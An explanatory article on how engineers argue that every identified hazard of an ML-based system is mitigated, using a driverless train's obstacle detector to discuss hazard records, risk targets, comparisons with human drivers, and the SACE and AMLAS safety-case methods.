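# Showing That All Identified Hazards Are Mitigated in AI-Enabled Systems

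## What does it mean to say that every identified hazard is mitigated?

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, and a mitigation is any measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developers list its hazards and argue that they have dealt with each one. They usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument is harder to make for systems that rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, an account of work at Siemens, lists the need to show "that all identified system hazards have been mitigated sufficiently"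 as one of the challenges of such systems.

The claim can also be a legal requirement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013, consolidated text of 2015) requires a company that makes a significant change to a European railway to declare in writing that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level". An independent body assesses the work before the company signs.

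### A detector that can fail in two directions

One example is a driverless regional train with a camera at the front, which the research project safe.trAIn worked on from 2022 to 2024. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes one of the project's aims as a safety argument for the train's AI-based obstacle detection. Existing driverless metros run in a protected environment, as Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, but people, animals and fallen trees can get onto an open regional line. With no driver in the cab, the train needs another way to monitor the track.

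In a simple version of the detector, the camera delivers several images a second. A neural network, in effect a very long arithmetic formula whose constants (the weights) come from training, gives each image a score for how likely it is that something is on the track. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an obstacle and the train brakes. Otherwise the detector reports a clear track.

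The main hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when something is on it. The opposite hazard is needless emergency braking, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. Thomas and Conrad's list of typical safety goals for driverless trains covers both. The train should avoid unjustified emergency braking, and it should recognise dangerous objects in its clearance envelope (the space it sweeps through) and people in that space or in the strip beside it, where the suction of a passing train could catch them. For cars, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, likewise list hard braking without cause as well as a lack of braking, because a vehicle behind may hit the one that stops.

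Changing the threshold on the same network reduces one hazard but increases the other. Suppose the developers lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. Faint figures in fog now count as obstacles, but so do some plastic bags and shadows. The train hits fewer people and makes more needless stops. A team that looked only at missed obstacles could report a large improvement even though it had shifted part of the risk to needless stops. Better information, from a second sensor or from more and better training data, can reduce both hazards at once.

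The European Commission defines risk as a combination of how often accidents and incidents cause harm and how severe that harm is. A mitigation can therefore reduce either the frequency or the severity of harm. A better network misses fewer obstacles. A speed limit in fog barely helps the network, but it shortens the braking distance and makes a collision less severe. The Commission also requires a hazard record, the official form of the hazard list, which documents each hazard, its origin, the measures against it and the organisation that has to manage it.

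The meaning of "hazard" differs slightly between industries. ISO, the international standards body, uses the word only for a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a detector's wrong output would only contribute to a hazard. The Commission defines a hazard as any "condition that could lead to an accident", which includes a false report of a clear track.

### Two routes to the same hazard

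Engineers have long thought of a hazard as the end of a chain that starts with a defect. A fault causes an error, and the error causes a failure. In the detector, a memory cell might stick at zero (the fault), which gives one of the network's weights a wrong value (the error), and the detector then reports a clear track in front of a fallen tree (the failure). Functional safety is the discipline that deals with such chains, and its basic standard is IEC 61508. Zeller summarises its focus as random hardware faults, such as the stuck cell, and systematic software faults, such as a programming mistake present in every copy.

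The other route to a hazard is a functional insufficiency, which is a limitation of a function's specification or performance and requires no defect. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards of this kind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an example of each type for an object detector. The specification is insufficient if developers choose a detection range that is too short for the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to operate), and the performance is insufficient if the detector finds too few of the obstacles within its range. An insufficiency has no effect until a circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the weak classification, and the triggering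 condition is whatever about the sign and the situation led to the mistake. Zeller uses the word "deficiency" for an insufficiency together with its triggering conditions.

Suppose a man in a grey coat is crouching between the rails at dusk, in fog, as the train approaches. The camera is working and captures an accurate image. The computer holds the weights that the developers released and runs the network without error. The network outputs a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports a clear track. An engineer who inspected the unit afterwards would find nothing to repair. The detector missed the man because the network has a low detection rate for low, grey, blurred shapes, and the fog, dusk, coat and posture together triggered this weakness.

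A single miss in a single image would probably not have mattered. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that a vehicle can make up for a momentary lack of braking by braking harder afterwards, but a miss that persists throughout the approach ends in a collision. A train is less able to recover this way than a car because it needs a longer distance to stop. So the hazard is usually a pattern of misses over time, and a count of wrong images gives only limited information about it.

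The reason to keep the second route separate from the first is practical. One could say that a network that misses crouching men has a systematic fault in its design, and ISO concedes that this reading is possible. The Commission's definition of a systematic failure, one that recurs under particular inputs or environmental conditions, also fits the man in the fog rather well. But ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers departures from an intended function that is presumed safe, and a safety case that dealt flawlessly with every such departure could leave the train's main hazard almost untouched. A stuck memory cell has a correct value to restore, whereas there is no correct set of weights on file for a network that misses a pedestrian. Engineers have to find out which conditions defeat the network and then change the network, the train around it or the conditions in which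 the train may run.

ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles. Thomas and Conrad expect the railways to adapt the approaches of the car and aviation industries in the coming years, because the railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on how to use or certify it.

### Why machine learning strains the claim

Machine learning weakens every step of the argument used to show that a hazard is under control in conventional software. That argument follows a documented chain from the hazard to a safety requirement, then to the code that implements the requirement, and finally to a test that exercises the code.

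The requirement itself is hard to write. Nobody can set down rules for what a person looks like in every coat, posture and light, so developers train a neural network on labelled images instead, which Zeller calls "specification by example". The data are then the only definition of the task, and Thomas and Conrad warn that such a definition may be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. If no training image contains a crouching man, for example, it is unclear whether the detector is required to find one. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), who also use a driverless regional train as their case in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe a semantic gap between the function that developers intend and the function that they specify. They attribute the gap to the network's parameters being set by training rather than directly by developers, and to the environment being too complex to specify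 in full. The size of the gap depends on where the system operates, since fog and heavy rain matter a great deal to a train but hardly at all to a vehicle that stays inside a factory.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) compared neural networks with DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, and found three problems. Thomas and Conrad apply these findings to trains.

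Aviation authorities expect traceability in both directions between requirements and code. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this lets a developer justify each line of code by a requirement that it implements. But a neural network's behaviour depends on weights that a training algorithm adjusted automatically, so no one can show an assessor which part of the detector implements "recognise persons beside the track".

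The second problem is coverage. Requirements coverage measures whether the tests exercise every requirement, and it fails for a network because nobody can spell out the detailed requirements that its weights express. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software, a branch that no test has reached may contain unintended behaviour. But a typical network has hardly any branches, and it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, whether the image shows a child or an empty track. A set of test images with no people in it could therefore reach 100% code coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single random input did so.

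The remaining problem is verification. Human reviewers cannot check an array of weights for accuracy and consistency by reading it, as they can with a requirement or a page of code. Tests on sets of images can replace part of that review.

DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a neural network can meet every objective for level D, largely because the objectives about detailed requirements do not apply there. Their result is useful for a minor advisory function in a cockpit, but it is little help with a detector whose failure can kill someone.

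Thomas and Conrad see a partial remedy in dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, such as "person on straight track, in fog, after dark". Each piece gets its own requirement, training data and tests, so an assessor can again trace a requirement to a result. Structural coverage remains unsolved because there is no generally accepted way to measure it for neural networks.

Small pieces also guard against misleading averages. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024), a method paper prompted by plans for driverless light rail in Berlin, warns that average performance may conceal rare kinds of situation in which a function is consistently poor. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, ten of them crouching in fog, and the detector misses only those ten. Its overall detection rate is 99.9%, but its detection rate for people crouching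 in fog is zero in this test.

### Three claims in one sentence

"All identified hazards are mitigated" is a short sentence that people often hear as one claim. It contains, or seems to contain, three:

1. The developers have found all the hazards.
2. Each hazard on the list has a mitigation.
3. The mitigations of each hazard are sufficient.

Hazard identification and mitigation can fail separately. A team may list "object on the track" but forget the people standing too close beside it. Every measure on the list may work perfectly, and a passing train may still injure someone on the edge of the ballast. The claim that every identified hazard is mitigated would still be literally true, because it covers only the hazards that somebody wrote down. The Commission also requires the company to look systematically for "all reasonably foreseeable hazards". Even so, incomplete hazard lists are one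 of the main reasons why safety cases that look sound turn out to be wrong.

Whether each hazard has a mitigation is the easiest part to check, so it is easily mistaken for the whole question. An assessor can simply look for blanks in the hazard record. Suppose the team has written "second sensor" against "obstacle missed in fog". If fog blinds the second sensor too, the entry is accurate but a person on the track is no safer. A blank can also be acceptable. The Commission lets a company stop analysing a hazard whose risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, as long as the company records the hazard and justifies the decision.

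Sufficiency is the hard part to show, and machine learning affects it most. Showing it requires an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain, and a reason to believe that the real system meets that criterion. It also requires rechecking the other hazards on the list, since a measure against one hazard can make another worse, as the lower threshold did. The Commission accordingly describes risk management as an iterative process that ends only when the company has shown that the system meets all the safety requirements.

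Goal structuring notation, which engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a common way to draw such an argument. The diagram starts with a claim, called a goal, for instance that the obstacle detector is acceptably safe for driverless operation on a certain line. Below it, a strategy explains how the claim is divided into smaller ones, in this case by hazard. Context boxes specify what the claims refer to, such as the operational design domain and the version of the hazard list. Engineers divide the smaller claims further, sometimes using fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into a hazard), until each claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

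In a drawing of this kind, a missing mitigation is easy to spot because the hazard has nothing underneath it. Hazards missing from the list in the context box are harder to spot, because the strategy takes that list as given unless the argument includes a separate claim that it is complete. Whether the mitigations are sufficient depends on the links at the bottom, between the evidence and the claims it supports. For example, the evidence might be that "the detector found 9,990 of the 10,000 people in the test images". To conclude from this that "the risk from missed people is acceptably low", the developers need a target to compare the figure with and grounds for thinking that the test images resemble conditions on the line. They also have to account for the ten people the detector missed.

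## How small must the remaining risk of each hazard be?

A running train can always hit something, so its developers need an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The criterion can be a number, a comparison with a risk people already accept, or a rule for when further effort is no longer worthwhile. Railways have no agreed criterion for a driverless train's obstacle detector, and the published proposals differ widely.

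### Three routes in European rail law

The European Commission gives railway companies three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow a code of practice, compare the new system with an existing one, or estimate the risk explicitly. A company may use a different method for each hazard.

A code of practice is a widely recognised set of rules, such as a safety standard. If the rules cover a hazard and the company follows them, the company needs no further calculation for that hazard. This works well for doors and brakes, where engineers have decades of experience. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry, so the approach does not yet work for the detector. They think some existing railway rules could still support an explicit risk estimate.

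The second route requires the new system to be at least as safe as a similar system that has proved safe under similar conditions. Driverless metros run on protected track, so only a few of their targets apply to an open regional line. The remaining candidate for comparison is the human driver. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues describe a German study, launched at the end of 2020, to identify the requirements under which automated trains would be at least as safe as manually operated ones.

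On the third route, analysts work out how often a hazard can be allowed to occur, given how bad the accident would be. Under the German standard DIN VDE V 0831-103, they take a function, such as protecting the train against obstacles, and list the ways it can fail. They assign each failure to an accident category and give credit for barriers, which are other things that might still prevent the accident. A driverless train gets little credit for barriers because nobody in the cab can step in. A table then gives the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest frequency, usually per hour, at which the hazard is allowed to occur.

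The procedure sets the same rate for any technology, whether the detector uses relays or a neural network. This is reasonable because a collision is equally harmful either way. But the rate is less exact than it looks, because combining even a few uncertain estimates can leave it uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

In 2015 the Commission added fixed design targets for technical failures that can lead directly to an accident. The limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if the accident would typically kill several people, and 10⁻⁷ if it would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. A company that demonstrates it meets the relevant limit does not have to reduce the risk further.

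### Criteria from outside the railway

British safety law is stricter on that last point. It requires a company to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company may refuse a further measure only if the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose thermal cameras for a fleet of 40 trains cost €50,000 per train, or €2 million in all, and the engineers expect them to prevent two deaths over the life of the fleet. If the country values preventing one death at €3 million, the benefit is €6 million and the company has to fit the cameras. If the engineers expect the cameras to prevent only a hundredth of a death, the benefit falls to €30,000 and the company can decline to fit them.

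The principle applies only between two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and the train is not allowed to run. A risk below the lower limit is so small that regulators do not normally ask for further reduction.

For cars, ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target. Developers can derive the criterion from the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or from a comparison with human drivers. The validation target is the value their tests must reach to support the claim that the system meets the criterion.

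The acceptable rate of misses can be much higher than the acceptable rate of injuries because most misses do no harm. For example, a criterion might allow one injury per 10 million operating hours to people the detector missed. If one miss in a hundred leads to an injury, because most people step off the track in time, the detector may miss someone once in 100,000 hours. A validation target could then be a certain number of hours on the line without a miss. Assuming that 99 people in 100 get away makes this target a hundred times easier to meet, so that assumption needs its own evidence.

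The criterion should also cover both causes of a hazard, defects and functional insufficiencies. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives the car itself in some conditions while a human stays ready to take over. The framework covers hardware and software faults, performance limitations and insufficient specifications together. For the train, misses caused by a stuck memory cell and misses caused by fog would count against the same allowance.

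### Different targets for the same function

Railway engineers often express targets as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that determines how rigorously they must develop a safety function and how often it may fail dangerously. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, with an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for SIL 1, 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

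Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues (2023) used explicit risk estimation to set targets for selected automated driving functions. The targets ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases, so the permitted failure rate varied by a factor of 100 depending on the function.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, for the obstacle detector of a slow freight train. Their hazard, too, is a false report of a clear track. They justify the rate by the number of people at risk, since a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They also cite the German research project ATO-RISK, which took SIL 3 as the strictest level obstacle detection would need and described conditions under which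 a lower level might suffice.

The safe.trAIn project chose a different kind of target for the obstacle detector on its regional passenger train, a 1% probability of failure on demand (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*). This is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed, which here means when there is an obstacle on the track. The project chose this measure because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. It treats the probability as 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. The detector may therefore miss ten obstacles in a set of test scenarios that contains 1,000.

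Even how this figure was derived is unclear. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system, in which the aim is to be "overall as good as driver", and names ATO-RISK and further analysis as its basis. Thomas and Conrad say the same 1% comes from explicit risk estimation that extends Braband's work. An assessor needs evidence about drivers if the figure rests on a comparison, but needs to see the accident categories and the barriers if it rests on an estimate.

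Newer work has not settled this question. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a European project on automated trains, derives safety requirements for three modules of the train's automation other than perception, which it leaves to a separate work package.

### From failures on demand to failures per hour

A 1% chance per obstacle and a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour are not directly comparable. To convert one into the other, an engineer has to know how often the detector faces a demand:

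misses per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands every 24 hours. With the safe.trAIn target, this gives

2/24 × 0.01 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour,

or one miss in 1,200 hours. A train in continuous operation would miss an obstacle about every 50 days. This is about 8,300 times the freight target, and it is also well outside the SIL scale, since even SIL 1 allows no more than 10⁻⁵ per hour. To meet the freight target at this demand rate, the detector could miss only about one obstacle in 830,000.

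Most of this gap depends on the demand rate, which is an assumption and not a measurement. The freight figure also counts occasions when the detector receives degraded data, for instance from dense fog or a covered sensor, so it does not mean that two obstacles a day lie on the track. The result changes quickly if demands are rarer:

| Assumed demand rate | Misses per hour at 1% failure on demand | Multiple of the freight target |
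|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,300 |
| One a month | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 140 |
| One a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| One in 11.4 years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

(The table assumes that the train runs around the clock.)

If Zeller is right that regional trains rarely meet obstacles, one of the lower rows may be more accurate. But even at one demand a year, the target for the passenger train is eleven times looser than the one for the freight train. One would expect the reverse, because Gleirscher and colleagues justify their figure by the smaller number of people at risk. The two teams set their targets for different trains and by different reasoning, so neither figure refutes the other. But a company defending either figure to an assessor would still have to explain the difference.

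A target per demand also leaves out exposure. Suppose two lines use the same detector, but one runs through empty farmland and the other passes a school where children cut across the rails. The detector could meet the 1% target on both lines, yet far more children would be at risk on the second. Under an hourly target, the company would have to account for this difference and add a fence or a speed limit. But an hourly target can also make a poor detector look good on a quiet line, where there is rarely anything to detect.

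Both forms of target are averages, so a team would need to set separate targets for conditions such as people crouching in fog.

### How good is a human driver?

"As good as a driver" is a difficult standard to apply because researchers find it hard to quantify how well drivers perform. Thomas and Conrad give two very different accounts of that performance.

A simple approach is to assume that a driver makes an error about once in 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour). Thomas and Conrad say that this would set a comparatively high bar for a perception system. They contrast it with work by Lahneche and colleagues (2024), who found that drivers have only a limited chance to notice an obstacle and react in time, and could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

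At the freight team's rate of two demands a day, 10⁻³ errors per hour is roughly 1.2% of demands, which happens to be close to the safe.trAIn target. In the other study, drivers failed to avoid 70% of the collisions. A detector that is "as good as a driver" could therefore fail in about one case in 80 or in more than two cases in three, depending on the benchmark.

However, the first figure counts human errors, while the second counts outcomes, which depend on the brakes and the line of sight as well as the driver. If a deer jumps onto the rails 100 metres ahead of a fast train, even a perfectly attentive driver will hit it.

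The 30% figure therefore does not justify a weak detector. A system that missed 70% of the people standing in plain view a kilometre away would be far worse than a human driver, even if its overall share of avoided collisions looked similar. The comparison would be fairer if developers counted as demands only the obstacles that came into view early enough for the train to stop or at least slow down. For these, about 1% may be a reasonable estimate of the human failure rate, but there is little evidence for it. For the remaining obstacles, a better detector helps only if it can detect them from further away than a person can.

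Thomas and Conrad conclude that using drivers as a reference needs to be reexamined. They point to a German working group that is preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human performance as a basis for specifying AI in automatic train operation.

### Two criteria at once

In 2021 a group of German safety researchers proposed that a safety case for an AI component should argue that the component meets two acceptance criteria. The first is a fixed target, such as a maximum failure rate, and the second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

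They do not rely on ALARP alone because a team's best effort may not be good enough. They give the example of a traffic sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have done everything reasonable with the technology of the day, but a car that failed to stop at that many stop signs would not be safe to drive.

A fixed target has the opposite weakness, because it gives developers no reason to reduce the risk further once they reach it, even if a large improvement would cost very little. This is a particular problem in machine learning, where methods improve so quickly that a target can soon look unambitious.

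Suppose the train's detector misses 0.8% of obstacles, which meets a 1% target, and two weeks of extra work on fog images would bring this down to 0.5%. Under ALARP, the team should still do the work. If the detector instead misses 3% after the team has tried every sensible measure, the team has satisfied ALARP, but the train is still not allowed to run without a driver because the detector does not meet the 1% target.

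The researchers' proposal also specifies which claims each kind of evidence supports. Nobody knows which network design or how much training data is "safe enough", so a fixed threshold for either would be arbitrary. Developers instead support the ALARP claim by showing that they kept improving the network until further effort brought little gain. Tests on fresh data support the claim about the target, with an allowance for statistical error because any test set is only a sample. The specification and the monitoring of the system in operation support both claims.

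The researchers expect two objections. An assessor could doubt that a team has done everything reasonable, because engineers do not yet know well which safety measures work best for AI. An assessor could also doubt the target, because so little practical experience supports it. The researchers would respond to both by collecting data in operation and correcting the argument over time. This helps with later versions but is less reassuring for people exposed to the first one.

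I think the proposal's scope is a bigger limitation, because somebody still has to choose the number. The researchers suggest a comparison with human performance as one possible source but leave open how to derive the number. For the train, this leads back to the dispute about drivers.

### One hazard or all of them

A target for each hazard does not limit the total. Suppose the hazard record has twenty entries and each hazard occurs at exactly its tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together they occur at

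20 × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in 500,000 hours. A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year covers 500,000 hours annually. It would therefore experience one hazardous event a year on average, although any single hazard would occur only once in 20 years.

Splitting one hazard into several can also raise the total risk permitted. A team could replace "obstacle missed" with "person missed", "vehicle missed" and "fallen tree missed", and give each the old target of 10⁻⁷. This would triple the permitted total for missed obstacles without changing the train. To avoid this, the team can fix the total first and divide it among the hazards. With a total of 10⁻⁷ and twenty equal shares, each hazard gets 5 × 10⁻⁹. But equal shares are rarely sensible, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than a collision with a person. For the same reason, a sum of hazard rates is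 only a first approximation to total risk.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, similarly requires manufacturers to evaluate what remains of each risk and then the overall remaining risk of the device, for which they may use different criteria. Neither text sets a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) write in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that the AI Act gives no structured argument for why a system that meets its requirements would be safe.

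Wolny and colleagues explain that AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The duties for such products apply from 2 August 2028, and those for uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set both dates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

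Article 9 of the AI Act does not apply directly to railway equipment. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for railways. Until it does, the developers of the driverless train must justify their targets by one of the three routes in the existing railway regulation.

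## What argument connects the list of hazards to the evidence?

A safety case needs a chain of claims that connects the hazard record to the test results. Engineers usually build it by making one claim for each hazard and then splitting that claim into one for each cause.

### The argument for a missed obstacle

For the driverless train, the chain could look like this:

1. The train is acceptably safe for driverless operation on this line.
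2. Every hazard in the hazard record is sufficiently mitigated.
3. The hazard "the detector reports a clear track when something is on it" is sufficiently mitigated, which here means that the detector misses at most 1% of obstacles.
4. The causes of a miss together account for no more than that 1%.
5. For each cause, a mitigation is in place and works well enough.

The evidence belongs under step 5. The entries below are invented, but a real table would have the same columns.

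| Cause of a miss | Share of the 1% | Mitigation | Evidence that it is in place | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck memory cell changes a weight | 0.1% | The computer checks the weights against a stored checksum and brakes if they differ | Inspection of the installed software | Engineers corrupt weights on purpose and record the response |
| Dirt covers the lens | 0.2% | The computer looks for blocked areas in the image and slows the train | Inspection of the installed software | Trial runs with dirty lenses |
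| The network gives people in fog too low a score | 0.6% | Developers retrain the network with more fog images | Training records, and the version number on each train | Recorded approaches to people in fog |
| A filter that combines successive images discards a real detection | 0.1% | The filter needs fewer detections before it reports an obstacle | Configuration record | Replay of recorded approaches |

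The last two columns are separate because a mitigation can be in place without working. Even if the team has added 20,000 fog images and installed the new version on every train, the network may still miss the man crouching between the rails.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. The shares in the table have to add up to 1%, because a limit of 1% for each of the four causes would allow a total of nearly 4%, as with separate targets for each hazard.

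### What the division takes for granted

Smaller claims support a larger one only if there is a reason they add up to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call this reason a side claim. They wrote argument templates for autonomous systems at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They note that diagrams often omit side claims to save space, but a real safety case has to state and justify them. Dividing a claim by hazard requires at least three side claims.

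One side claim is that the list of hazards is adequate. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the list was incomplete. An AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer had gone through a hazard analysis during design, but a hazardous condition that was not on the list emerged in clinical use. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis.

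The mitigations must also not undermine one another. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that some controls conflict with others and that a control can introduce new failures, so they recommend reviewing every control for these problems. Suppose the train also gets a thermal camera and brakes if either camera signals an obstacle. Like a lower threshold, the second camera reduces the number of people missed but adds needless stops, because the train now brakes for false alarms from either camera. Nobody will notice this conflict if different people maintain the claims about the two hazards and neither group reads the other's claims.

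Finally, a mitigation that serves several hazards or causes must still count as one mitigation. The hazard record might list the thermal camera under "person missed in fog", "person missed in darkness" and "main camera fails", but one blown fuse would remove the safeguard from all three. Double counting can also make the estimated risk too low. If the thermal camera misses one person in ten, an analyst who credits it once for fog and again for darkness might conclude that it misses only one in a hundred on a foggy night. The correct figure is still one in ten at best, because there is only one camera.

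A simple remedy is to make one claim about the thermal camera, with its own evidence, and have every hazard that depends on the camera refer to that claim. An assessor can then quickly see how much of the safety case would fail if the camera did. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for a similar check on architecture. A single problem can disable both a sensor and its monitor if they rely on the same input data.

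### SACE: the argument for the whole train

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for making this argument, one for the whole autonomous system and one for the learned component inside it.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the method for the whole system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has eight stages, each with a reusable argument pattern in goal structuring notation. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. SACE leaves the meaning of "sufficiently safe" to other guidance, so the 1% target for the train would have to come from outside the method.

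The argument divides the top claim into two, that the system is safe within its intended operating conditions and that it remains safe if it leaves them. This matters whenever a restriction serves as a mitigation. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot tell when it has left its permitted conditions. Similarly, a rule that the train must not run in thick fog protects people on the track only if the train, or somebody in a control centre, recognises thick fog in time.

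Within the intended conditions, SACE makes one claim for each hazardous scenario. A scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. To find the scenarios, analysts compare the real state of the world with the system's belief about it and go through the possible decisions. Hawkins and colleagues do this for an indoor robot with an object in its path. The same analysis for the train might start as follows:

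| Real state of the track | Train's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Carry on | Collision |
| Person | Clear | Carry on | Collision |
| Person | Person | Brake | Safe if there is enough distance |
| Clear | Person | Brake | Standing passengers may fall |
| Clear | Clear | Carry on | Safe |

In the first row, the detector worked correctly but the train still hit someone, perhaps because of a fault in the braking logic. A safety case that covered only the detector would not address this kind of failure.

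Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief out of the definition of a scenario because they regard a wrong belief as a possible cause. In their terms, the first two rows describe one hazardous scenario, "the train carries on with a person on the track", and a false report of a clear track is one possible cause. Under European rail law, a company could list the false report as a hazard. Either approach can work, but a team that mixes them in one list will count some risks twice.

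Each scenario's claim is that its risk is sufficiently mitigated if the system meets its safe operating concept. This concept is mainly a set of safety requirements for the behaviour of the whole system, such as "the train shall stop before reaching any person who is visible from 600 metres". It can also include tighter limits for special circumstances. For example, a shuttle bus whose long-range sensors have failed might continue at low speed.

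The condition separates two jobs that need different people. Before anyone builds the train, railway experts can judge whether the requirements would be enough if the train met them. Engineers then have to show that the train does meet them. After an accident, the distinction also helps investigators determine whether the requirements were inadequate or the train failed to meet them.

### Failures that the design itself brings in

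Under SACE, engineers then work down through the levels of the design, from the train to its subsystems and their components. At each level, they translate the requirements from the level above into more detailed ones. They must also explain why meeting a lower requirement achieves the purpose of the upper one, not just record that the two are linked.

A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. SACE's sixth stage, hazardous failures management, deals with this. Analysts take the design at one level and look for ways in which it could deviate from its intended behaviour. For early designs, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group applies a fixed set of guidewords to each element. For an obstacle detector, the guidewords might lead to questions like these:

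- *Less*: could the detector report one person when there are two?
- *Part of*: could it detect only a person's legs and misjudge the distance?
- *Other than*: could it take a person for a signal post?
- *Intermittent*: could it find a person in some images and lose them in others?
- *Erroneous but credible*: could it place a person on the neighbouring track, where nobody would question the report?

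Once the engineers have chosen components, they can use more specific methods and draw on what is known about each product. For example, a camera might perform badly when the sun is low and bright.

Every failure that could lead to harm needs a mitigation. The engineers can change the design, restrict how the system operates or add a safety requirement. In one of the guidance's examples, an office robot's sensor may fail to detect translucent walls, so the designers propose adding a different type of sensor. After any design change, the analysts have to search for failures again, because the change may have introduced new ones. Repeating the search supports the side claim that mitigations do not defeat one another.

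For each failure, the argument pattern contains one claim that mitigations are in place and another that they are sufficient. These claims resemble step 5 of the argument for the train. The documents suggested as evidence for the first claim are the list of requirements, the justification of the design or the safe operating concept. The suggested evidence for the second is the safety analysis. This evidence is weaker than it looks because none of it is a test of the finished system.

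Engineers run tests at the eighth stage, where they verify the requirements one by one. A mitigation written as a new safety requirement will therefore be tested. But the engineers may instead decide that the existing design already handles a failure, for instance because it has a spare sensor, and record this in the design justification. The pattern does not require a separate test of that judgement. A careful team would make it a requirement anyway, so that someone has to test what the train does when a sensor is disconnected.

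For each requirement that the team verifies by testing, the pattern requires evidence that the system passed the tests. The team must also argue that there were enough test cases for the intended conditions, that the test process was trustworthy, and that the test platform was sufficiently like the real system.

### AMLAS: the argument for the learned component

SACE stops short of individual components. For those that use machine learning, it refers engineers to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson and colleagues divide into six stages:

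1. *Scoping* states which system safety requirements apply to the component and in what setting.
2. *Requirements* translates these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. *Data management* shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough.
4. *Model learning* records how the developers chose and trained the model and why.
5. *Verification* tests the model on data that the developers have not used, and adds mathematical proofs where this is feasible.
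6. *Deployment* shows that the model still meets its requirements on the real hardware and that someone will notice if conditions change.

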